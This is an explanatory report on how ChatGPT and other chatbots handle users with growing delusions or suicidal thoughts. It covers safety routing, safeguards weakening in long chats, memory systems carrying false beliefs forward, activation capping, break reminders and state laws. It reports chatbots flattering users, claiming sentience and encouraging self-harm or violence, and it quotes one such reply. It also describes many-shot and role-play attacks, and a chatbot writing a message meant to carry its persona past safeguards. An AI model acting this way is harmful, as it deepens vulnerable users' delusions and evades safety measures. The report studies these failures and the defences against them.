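OpenAI seems to have soon made the trigger for switching much broader. Its announcement had given acute distress as an example, but Turley later wrote that ChatGPT might switch when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Even so, a question about whether numbers change over time is neither sensitive nor obviously emotional. If approval reward were the chatbot's only flaw, such a question would stay with the same model and get the same agreeable answer.

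The classifier might well have reacted when Brooks wrote that his brother suspected mania. The reasoning model would then have answered that one message, perhaps very well, but the original model would have resumed answering when he went back to encryption.

The ordinary router could have helped him by accident, because it sent hard questions to a reasoning model to get better answers, and his theory raised plenty of them. The reasoning model might have found the errors in his theory, or it might have built a more convincing argument for them. For this kind of delusion, it would make sense to switch models based on other signs, for example when a user with no relevant training claims a world-changing discovery and starts contacting the authorities. This would also affect some real inventors, but they would lose little by having a more careful model check their work.

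### Users' objections

Many paying subscribers were furious when they noticed the switching in September 2025, according to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. They had paid to choose a model, but they couldn't turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and said the model menu only appeared to offer a choice. Subscribers also commonly complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

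Some also thought the trigger was far too sensitive. A user called Lex tested the system and found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness. One user's tests can't establish how often this happened across ChatGPT, but the result is what one would expect from a low threshold. At the invented 1% rate of wrong flags, someone who sent 50 ordinary messages a day would get an unwanted switch about once every two days.

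Turley replied that the system resembled the existing routing for questions that need more thought, and that its purpose was always to give answers in line with the Model Spec. This explains why OpenAI thought it could override a user's choice, but not why it did so without telling users, who have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it.

There is a case for some discretion about why the model was switched. A notice that read "we think you are in distress" could shame a person who was distressed and insult one who wasn't, and it would show users how to rephrase a message to avoid the switch. A small label naming the model that wrote the reply would avoid the shame and insult, and would give users much less help in avoiding the switch. It would also help someone who already fears hidden manipulation. If the chatbot's voice changes abruptly and he later learns that the company secretly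 switched models, that fact could seem to confirm his false beliefs.

The objection to being switched at all is weaker. A company can reasonably decline to let its most agreeable model answer a suicidal user, just as it can withdraw a model altogether. But some of the people who protested relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, and a colder reply in the middle of an intimate conversation can be upsetting. The switch also doesn't protect anyone who responds by moving to a less cautious chatbot.

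### What became of the router

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for people on the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The change removed little protection for people in obvious distress, because under the October arrangement the router would have sent them to an Instant model anyway. A free user with a grand mathematical theory lost more, because a hard question would no longer go to the reasoning model automatically.

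In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model that had given the router its clearest purpose. Subscribers still had automatic switching from Instant to Thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, they could turn it off by the middle of the year, and when it was on, ChatGPT might not show that it had switched if the reasoning was brief.

OpenAI also adjusts how long its reasoning models think. In January 2026, it shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. That preference is understandable when people want a recipe or a summary, but it is weak evidence of how much thinking a model needs to notice that a user is becoming manic.

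The distinction between the two kinds of model became less clear in August 2026, when Instant and Thinking both began to use GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, with a slider to set the amount of thought, as 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI announced that free users would get a "Think" button for harder questions. These controls suit people who know their question is hard, but someone who is sure that he has cracked encryption, or that life isn't worth living, has little reason to use them.

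On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers as well, but said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this in October. OpenAI later removed that sentence, but the removal doesn't show that the switching has stopped. The notices did not explain what now counts as a safety purpose or which model takes over, so users can't tell from them whether a mistaken belief would trigger a switch if they seemed happy with it.

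## Do safeguards hold in long conversations and across chats?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The company was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond safely when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another.

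OpenAI has since reported that its safeguards work better in long conversations and across chats, but only for self-harm and violence. It has said much less about delusions that build up over weeks. In experiments, longer conversation histories made some models more likely to reinforce a delusion, and memory systems often kept a user's false belief but lost the objections to it.

### Why long conversations might weaken safe behaviour

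A language model adapts to patterns in the text of a conversation, an ability called in-context learning. This lets it write a fourth product description in the same style as three that a user pastes in. Nicholls and colleagues explain that the same ability can work against safety training. Attackers exploit it by filling a prompt with examples of a chatbot giving forbidden answers. The more examples they include, the more likely the model is to give another. If a user has a growing delusion, 200 earlier replies that treat it as real could have much the same effect, even though he isn't trying to attack the model.

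The original ChatGPT was less exposed to this because it could process only about 3,000 words at a time and soon lost the start of a conversation. Some current models can process more than a million tokens (word fragments).

Safety training may also include too few long conversations. OpenAI hasn't said how long its training examples are, but many real exchanges are short. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.5 turns per user in WildChat, a commonly used collection of real chats. If safety examples are about as short, a model gets little practice at disagreeing with someone after hundreds of friendly messages. This is plausible, but none of the experiments below tests it directly.

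A model might also get stuck in a role. In pretraining it learns to imitate many characters, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. Once it has responded as a conscious being with a special bond to the user, it may continue in that role.

### What happens as the history grows

Moore and colleagues also ran *DelusionEval*, the test built from real chat logs, with more of the original conversation included before each passage. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

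As the conversation history grew, GPT-5.4 became more likely to show delusional behaviours and less likely to discourage violence. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and that of relational behaviours, such as professing love, by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy. These estimates control for how often the chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the conversation, so the model wasn't only copying its past replies.

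But the extra messages also contained more of the user's own beliefs, which could have influenced the model regardless of length. Giving a model a long history unrelated to the user can help separate the two effects. Jain and colleagues did this in a study of 38 students at US colleges, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and measured how often the models found no fault with the person asking. With a synthetic conversation as the history, this rate rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the students' own conversations, it rose by 25% for Llama 4 Scout and did not change significantly for GPT-5.1.

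More history can also make a model safer. Nicholls and colleagues held a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT in September 2025, the month before OpenAI retrained GPT-5. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and begun helping Lee log evidence that reality was a simulation. The team then sent 16 test messages to five models, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the history grew, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 intervened more firmly. The safer models often took responsibility for the earlier replies to keep Lee from feeling betrayed when they changed course.

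GPT-5.2 improved with more context while the newer GPT-5.4 got worse, which may be because the histories were very different. Lee's role-played decline is blatant by the end, when he believes he can edit reality, whereas the *DelusionEval* logs come from long, varied conversations with 18 people. A longer history gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, but also more text that treats the delusion as normal. Which has the greater effect probably depends on how obvious the delusion is and what the model learned in training. Deleting older messages would make the model less inclined to agree with the delusion, but it would also remove evidence that something is wrong.

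In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026) tested three models in long mental health conversations. They argue that the real danger now lies less in obviously forbidden phrases than in a chatbot's repeated attempts to comfort the user, which gradually take it past limits it would have kept to at the start. A classifier that checks one message at a time could miss this drift, because each reply can look acceptable on its own.

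### Does the model slip out of character?

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which make up its internal state. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, including a ghost, a lawyer and a bard, and averaged its activations for each one. They subtracted the average across these characters from the average for the model's normal manner, which gave a direction in the space of activations. A reply's position along this direction indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

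The team then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious, two subjects that come up often in accounts of chatbot delusions. When the user in one staged chat about AI consciousness mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real".

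Models that had moved further from the assistant character were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Leaving that character isn't harmful in itself, since a model playing an angel is about as far from it as one playing a demon but does less harm.

Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, and concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position. When Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it most of the way back to its usual character. A model may therefore seem stuck in a role mainly because the user keeps writing messages that call for it, rather than because it took up the role earlier.

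Still, a man who calls his chatbot Anima does so because it took that name earlier, so his latest message reflects that history. A question about train times might make the chatbot respond as an ordinary assistant for one reply, but his next message to Anima might bring the persona back. The conversations were also far shorter than those in the chat logs.

The researchers also tested a remedy called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant character. At certain layers of the model, it adjusts the activations *h* as follows:

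$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the direction of the assistant character, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. As an invented example, suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. At position 8, the smaller of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3 and returns the model to 5.

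Capping cut harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the chat about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. These replays are only a few case studies on models much less capable than frontier models, and Lu and colleagues regard using capping in real products as an open problem.

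### What the chat logs show

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the chat logs from which *DelusionEval* drew its passages. The logs contain 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages using the scoring method that *DelusionEval* later reused. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. Of the chatbots' messages, it labelled 21.2% as claiming or hinting at sentience and more than 70% as sycophantic.

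After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. In the three messages after a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. Affection may keep people talking, which may in turn produce more affection. Or the most attached users may write more messages of every kind. The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show that long conversations cause delusions.

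The researchers checked every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent by hand. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another.

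These delusions rarely stayed within a single chat. The 19 people had 4,761 conversations between them, about 250 each. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was 82 because a few were very long. A limit on conversation length would have interrupted those few, but the users could have continued in a new chat.

Some users carried the delusion into new chats themselves. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The user then pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept refining it. Turning off ChatGPT's memory would not have stopped this. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

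### How memory carries a belief into a new chat

*PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as a failure in which a stored belief or personal trait sways an answer that should not depend on it.

Jain and colleagues found signs of this when they gave models a memory profile of each student. Agreement in personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 again showed no significant change.

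Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested something closer to a delusion. They generated short conversations in which a user holds a specific misconception, then asked a model a question to which that misconception would give the wrong answer. The model saw either the full conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. The researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly without any history, and counted how often it now switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

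| What the model saw before the question | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On moral questions, a few dozen words of notes from a conversation did far more damage than the whole conversation. Bensal and colleagues mainly attribute this to the step that turns a chat into notes, because it keeps the user's claim and drops the context that corrects it. In an invented example, a man says his sister is poisoning his food, and the chatbot replies that nothing he has described suggests this. If the system stores only "User's sister is poisoning his food", his next chat begins with the accusation but not the reply.

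Disagreement from the chatbot helped some systems more than others. When the chatbot criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate of wrong answers on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Having the user admit the mistake worked much better, bringing Mem0's rate down to 6.9%. But a deluded person is unlikely to do that, since resistance to contrary evidence is part of what defines a delusion.

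GPT-5.2's results are compatible with the finding that GPT-5.1 was unaffected by memory profiles, since the two are different models and were tested on different tasks. The students' profiles came from two weeks of everyday queries, while Bensal and colleagues' notes contained the error that the question was about. A model could avoid flattering a user whose detailed profile it has and still accept a false statement from its notes.

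None of these experiments used ChatGPT's own memory, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT is unknown.

### OpenAI's remedies for self-harm and violence

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. The figure is more impressive because OpenAI used a new set of long test conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were likely to go wrong. But the users in these conversations ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the test doesn't measure whether the models affirm a user's despair. OpenAI's tests for delusions also used very long conversations, but it did not publish how the scores changed with length.

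In two posts in spring 2026, OpenAI addressed requests that look harmless by themselves. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, said that a risk may become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. Two weeks later, on 14 May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described two remedies. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request, and had introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs into other chats.

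Suppose a woman writes on Monday that she won't be here for her birthday, and on Wednesday asks in a new chat how strong her sleeping pills are. Without Monday's message, her question looks like an ordinary one about medicine. A safety summary of Monday's chat allows ChatGPT to leave out dangerous details and ask how she is.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create them and how far back they should reach. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who was never at risk. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary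 replies written with and without the summaries.

Safety summaries directly address the risk that a chatbot misses across chats. They do less about memory carry-over, because the chatbot's ordinary memory can still insert the user's belief into a new chat.

OpenAI reported these improvements in safe responses on deliberately hard tests. The results across chats are from GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI gave no absolute rates. The right-hand column is calculated from the gains.

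| Test | Gain in safe responses | Lowest possible failure rate before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 33% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 14% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across chats | 39% | 28% |
| Harm to others, across chats | 52% | 34% |

A relative gain alone doesn't show how many failures remain. A rise in safe responses from 20% to 30% is a 50% gain, but 70% of responses are still unsafe. A rise from 64% to 96% is also a 50% gain, but leaves only 4% unsafe.

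The gains do limit how good the earlier results can have been. If a share *s* of responses was safe before and the gain was *g*, the new share is *s*(1 + *g*). This can't exceed 100%, so *s* was at most 1/(1 + *g*). For a gain of 50%, *s* was at most 67%, so at least a third of the earlier responses in long self-harm conversations were unsafe. This assumes that OpenAI reported relative gains. If it meant percentage points, at least half were unsafe.

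The tests evidently measured different things, which would explain why this seems to conflict with the 95% claim. In October the user asked for instructions for self-harm, while in May the danger became clear only gradually. Apparently, OpenAI's models could reliably refuse the open request but often failed when they had to connect an innocent-looking question with something the user had written much earlier.

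### Delusions that build up over weeks

OpenAI says its May work focuses on self-harm and harm to others. The company says it may explore similar methods in other areas, such as biology and cyber safety, but it does not name delusions among these areas.

The October 2025 retraining addresses delusions within a single long chat, since the tests checked whether the model could change course after earlier bad replies. A user may have spent three weeks on an unchecked theory and stopped sleeping, but neither the October announcement nor the May one describes a way to alert ChatGPT to this when he opens a new chat. Unless he mentions it or the ordinary memory happens to include it, the model has to judge his next question without that information.

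Delusions are harder to summarise than suicidal intent because a note that someone is deluded records a judgement about their beliefs, rather than an event such as a mention of suicide. That judgement can be wrong, since some people who say that a former partner is following them are right. A delusion may also grow so slowly that no single message would prompt a note.

A note could instead record only what happened. For Allan Brooks, it might have recorded that he had asked dozens of times whether his discovery was real and that his brother suspected mania. The chatbot would then have had reason to be cautious in a new chat, without being told that his mathematics was false. But the company would have to keep such notes for weeks for them to be useful, and many users would find that intrusive.

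*AI Psychosis* (2026) uses a score to track how much delusion-related language a user produces during a conversation. This language increased substantially less when the chatbot's replies took the current score into account. Because the score measures language rather than illness, a novelist working on a conspiracy thriller might also score high.

As a simpler change to memory, Bensal and colleagues suggest storing the chatbot's side of the conversation along with the user's claims, or summarising the whole exchange. Both approaches reduced sycophancy in their tests without making the system worse at recalling facts. This would help someone whose chatbot had objected to his belief, because the objection would carry over to the next chat. But Brooks's chatbot had agreed with him for three weeks, so a fuller record would mostly have preserved its agreement.

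## Do break reminders and warnings to users help?

Break reminders and warnings are meant to change what the user does, while retraining and routing change the chatbot's replies. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, and California and New York have since required some chatbots to show notices.

Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether break reminders or warnings reduce validation failures or the resulting harm. Indirect evidence suggests that these messages help some people a little, and that users experiencing delusions are among the least likely to benefit.

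### ChatGPT's reminder

During long ChatGPT sessions, OpenAI uses a pop-up headed "Just checking in" to tell users they have been chatting a while and ask, "is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so users can continue with one click. OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the pop-up appears or give figures on how many people stop. In *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, published on launch day, 9to5Mac was sceptical that the prompts would work and wanted to see data.

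OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the reminders "so they feel natural and helpful". That goal may conflict with their purpose, which is to interrupt. A reminder that gets someone to close the laptop at 3 a.m. may well irritate him, and a reminder can feel natural because he barely notices it. If OpenAI tunes the reminders to users' reactions, it could end up with ones that users don't mind because they ignore them. Time spent in the product would be a better measure, since OpenAI says in the same post that less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked.

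Break reminders are based on the assumptions that harm grows with time in a single session and that users will stop when prompted. Drift in long conversations gives the first assumption some support. But delusions often build up across many sessions, as in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

The second assumption fits someone who has lost track of time, but it fits Allan Brooks much less well. He spent 300 hours chatting over 21 days, which is more than 14 hours a day. He thought he had broken the world's encryption, so he had an urgent reason to click "Keep chatting".

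### What a pause could change

A break might end the conversation before the model's replies get worse, but only if the user doesn't come back to the same chat. Apart from the user's new message, the model reads the same text after a ten-hour break as after a ten-second one. Starting a new chat would remove the history, although ChatGPT's memory could still carry the belief into the new one.

A break might also give the user time to doubt his belief. He may sleep, which could matter a great deal for the driver who has been awake for two nights, or he may talk to someone. But he is likely to take his doubts back to the chatbot, as Brooks says he did when his brother suspected mania. Brooks gave up his belief only after consulting a different chatbot, so a pop-up that suggests showing the idea to someone else might help more than one that only suggests a rest.

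### The trial of chatbot use and loneliness

The largest relevant experiment is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

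People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end of the trial. This is a correlation, though people often use it to argue for time limits. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, and lonely people may chat more. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but it can't rule out that something else in their lives during those four weeks made them both lonelier and more talkative.

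The randomised comparisons are between types of chatbot and types of conversation. At the same level of use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, though the advantage faded among heavier users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. These comparisons are not purely randomised, because they adjust for time spent chatting, which the assigned voice affected. People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for text. That difference is a purely randomised result, and it shows that a design choice can lengthen use.

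On average, participants became a little less lonely over the month but socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused these changes. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that the team first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so the baseline includes any dependence that formed in the first days.

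The trial also differs greatly from the cases that prompted the reminders. Participants averaged about five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, and Brooks averaged about 30 times as much as that user. The trial did not measure delusions or test a reminder. OpenAI could test one fairly easily by showing the pop-up to a random half of the users whose sessions run long, then comparing how soon users in each half return and how the chatbot answers them when they do.

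### What breaks do for gamblers

Researchers have tested interruptions far more thoroughly on gamblers than on chatbot users. The gambling trials show how people respond when software prompts them to pause, but they are only an analogy, because a slot machine doesn't discuss the player's beliefs.

Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, used to impose a 90-second break after about an hour of continuous online play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from spring 2020 in which the operator randomly gave some players breaks of 5 or 15 minutes instead. Players who got longer breaks voluntarily stayed away longer afterwards and more often used a logout button on the pop-up. Most of this effect disappeared when the experiment ended, and what remained was mainly among players who had sat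 through many long breaks. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that the length of the break made no difference to how much players staked once they returned.

ChatGPT's reminder is weaker than the mildest break in this experiment because users can dismiss it immediately. The results don't show that a break as short as 90 seconds has any effect, since even the control group had to wait that long. The unchanged stakes also suggest that people can take a longer pause and then carry on much as before.

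Pop-up messages that don't enforce a pause have a mixed record. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviews nine studies of generic pop-ups, several of which found no benefit. In one, warnings slowed down winning players but not losing ones. The wording may matter too. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, messages that asked players whether they needed to think about a break had more effect than messages that only gave information. ChatGPT's reminder also asks a question, which makes it the more promising kind.

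The most encouraging result comes from a small experiment described in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, in which 59 students set their own spending limit and then played a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who got a pop-up reminder kept to their limit, compared with 43% of those who got no reminder. The reminder helped students do something they had already decided to do, whereas ChatGPT's pop-up doesn't refer to any decision the user has made. It might work better if users could set a limit while calm and the pop-up showed it to them later.

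### "You are not talking to a human"

New York requires a different message, which tells users that they are not communicating with a human. State Assembly member Alex Bores explained why in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that the reminder interrupts the growing attachment.

That is plausible for a user who is drifting into a romance with a character, but the notice is much less useful against a delusion. Brooks never thought ChatGPT was a person, and may have trusted its assessment of his mathematics partly because it was a computer. Someone who believes his chatbot is a newly conscious being also knows that it isn't human, so the notice doesn't contradict anything he believes.

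In an opinion paper of February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Campos-Castillo argued that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek one out, and could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A lonely user may hear that the one companion he confides in doesn't exist. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that they expect less harm in less emotionally intense conversations. They call for research into how best to deliver reminders. Their argument is a reason to run trials but isn't strong evidence that reminders do harm.

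### Would it help to warn users about flattery?

A warning that the chatbot tends to agree with people addresses the problem more directly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how far such a warning could protect even a user who reasons perfectly. This user, an ideal Bayesian, changes her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

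In one of their examples, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. Each round of the conversation goes like this:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
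3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks it at random. A sycophantic reply picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. The parameter π is the share of replies that are sycophantic.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

Suppose she starts at 50%, says that vaccines are dangerous, and gets a reply that supports this. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Such evidence would turn up 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe, so her new belief is

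$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{reply}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

At 60% confidence, she is more likely to voice the same fear again, and a sycophantic chatbot will support it again. Each supporting reply multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5. After 12 more replies for the belief than against it, she is over 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how many reached this point within 100 rounds.

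| | Chatbot can invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **User assumes it is impartial** | More spirals than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1; half of all conversations at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 |
| **User knows it may be sycophantic** | Far fewer spirals; still more than with an impartial chatbot for π from 0.1 to 0.5 | Fewer than for an unwarned user; still more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 |

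A chatbot that never states a falsehood can still mislead a perfect reasoner by choosing which true evidence to present. When the user voices the false belief, a fully sycophantic chatbot can find true evidence for it unless both available pieces point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time. It therefore supports the false belief in 64% of those rounds. When she voices the truth, it supports the false belief only if both pieces do, which happens 16% of the time. These rates imply that once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most replies will favour it. An impartial chatbot favours the falsehood in 40% of rounds, whatever she believes.

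The warned user does better because she gives less weight to the chatbot's agreement. At first she considers every value of π equally likely, so she expects about half of the replies to be flattery. If the chatbot can invent evidence, she expects a supporting reply 80% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 70% of the time if they are safe, so one such reply raises her belief that they are dangerous from 50% to only 53%. As the conversation goes on, she also learns how sycophantic the chatbot is. Blatant flattery is easy to detect, so spirals become rarer once π reaches 0.6. Flattery made of selected truths is harder to detect, and for warned users it caused more spirals than invented evidence did.

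A real warning would probably achieve less. The simulated user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and always allows for it, whereas people who read a line of small print learn only that flattery is possible. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became wary while others accepted it, one calling it manipulation but "not in a bad way". Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues who called endorsing models "objective" might not have applied a warning to the replies they were reading.

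In other respects the model overstates the risk. Its user starts out giving the belief even odds, which is too high for a claim like having broken the world's encryption. If she started at one chance in 1,000, she would need a lead of 29 supporting replies instead of 12, and at first she would hardly ever voice the belief, so the chatbot would rarely have a chance to support it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that spirals are rarer when the user starts out more sceptical, though they say the pattern across conditions stays the same. The model explains how a suspicion becomes certainty better than it explains where an outlandish suspicion comes from.

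The simulated user also has nobody else to ask. Her belief doesn't change between rounds, so a break wouldn't lower it, but evidence from an independent source would. This is another argument for reminders that direct people to someone else.

### What California and New York require

The two states' laws differ in whom they cover and what the notice must contain.

| Law | Who gets regular notices | When | Content |
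|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | Not human |
| California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; not human |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from 1 July 2027 | Children | Periodically during extended use | Usage reminders; AI notices |

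The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) doesn't require the notice to suggest a break. The governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, still described the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), adults get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have given every user a notice at the start and every three hours. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but the final law contains neither provision.

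SB 243's three-hour interval between reminders is long, and the law doesn't define when an interaction counts as continuing. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours before school, again in the afternoon and again at night might therefore never see one. Brooks would have got none in California because he was an adult. In New York he might have seen several a day, if the law there covers ChatGPT, but they would have told him something he already knew.

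On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which repeals and replaces California's three-hour reminder for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). They expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. By default, it will limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and lasting memory, with some exceptions on memory from age 16, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. These limits do more than any pop-up, because a child can't simply dismiss them, and turning off memory stops beliefs from one chat carrying over into the next. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the same protections to everyone.

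New York is also moving from requiring notices to regulating what chatbots say. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bans companion chatbots from flattering children or suggesting that the chatbots have emotions, among other things, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. That report says the law takes effect on 1 January, but Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says June 2027. If the ban works, children will need warnings about flattery less, but it may be hard to enforce because several of its categories are broad or undefined.

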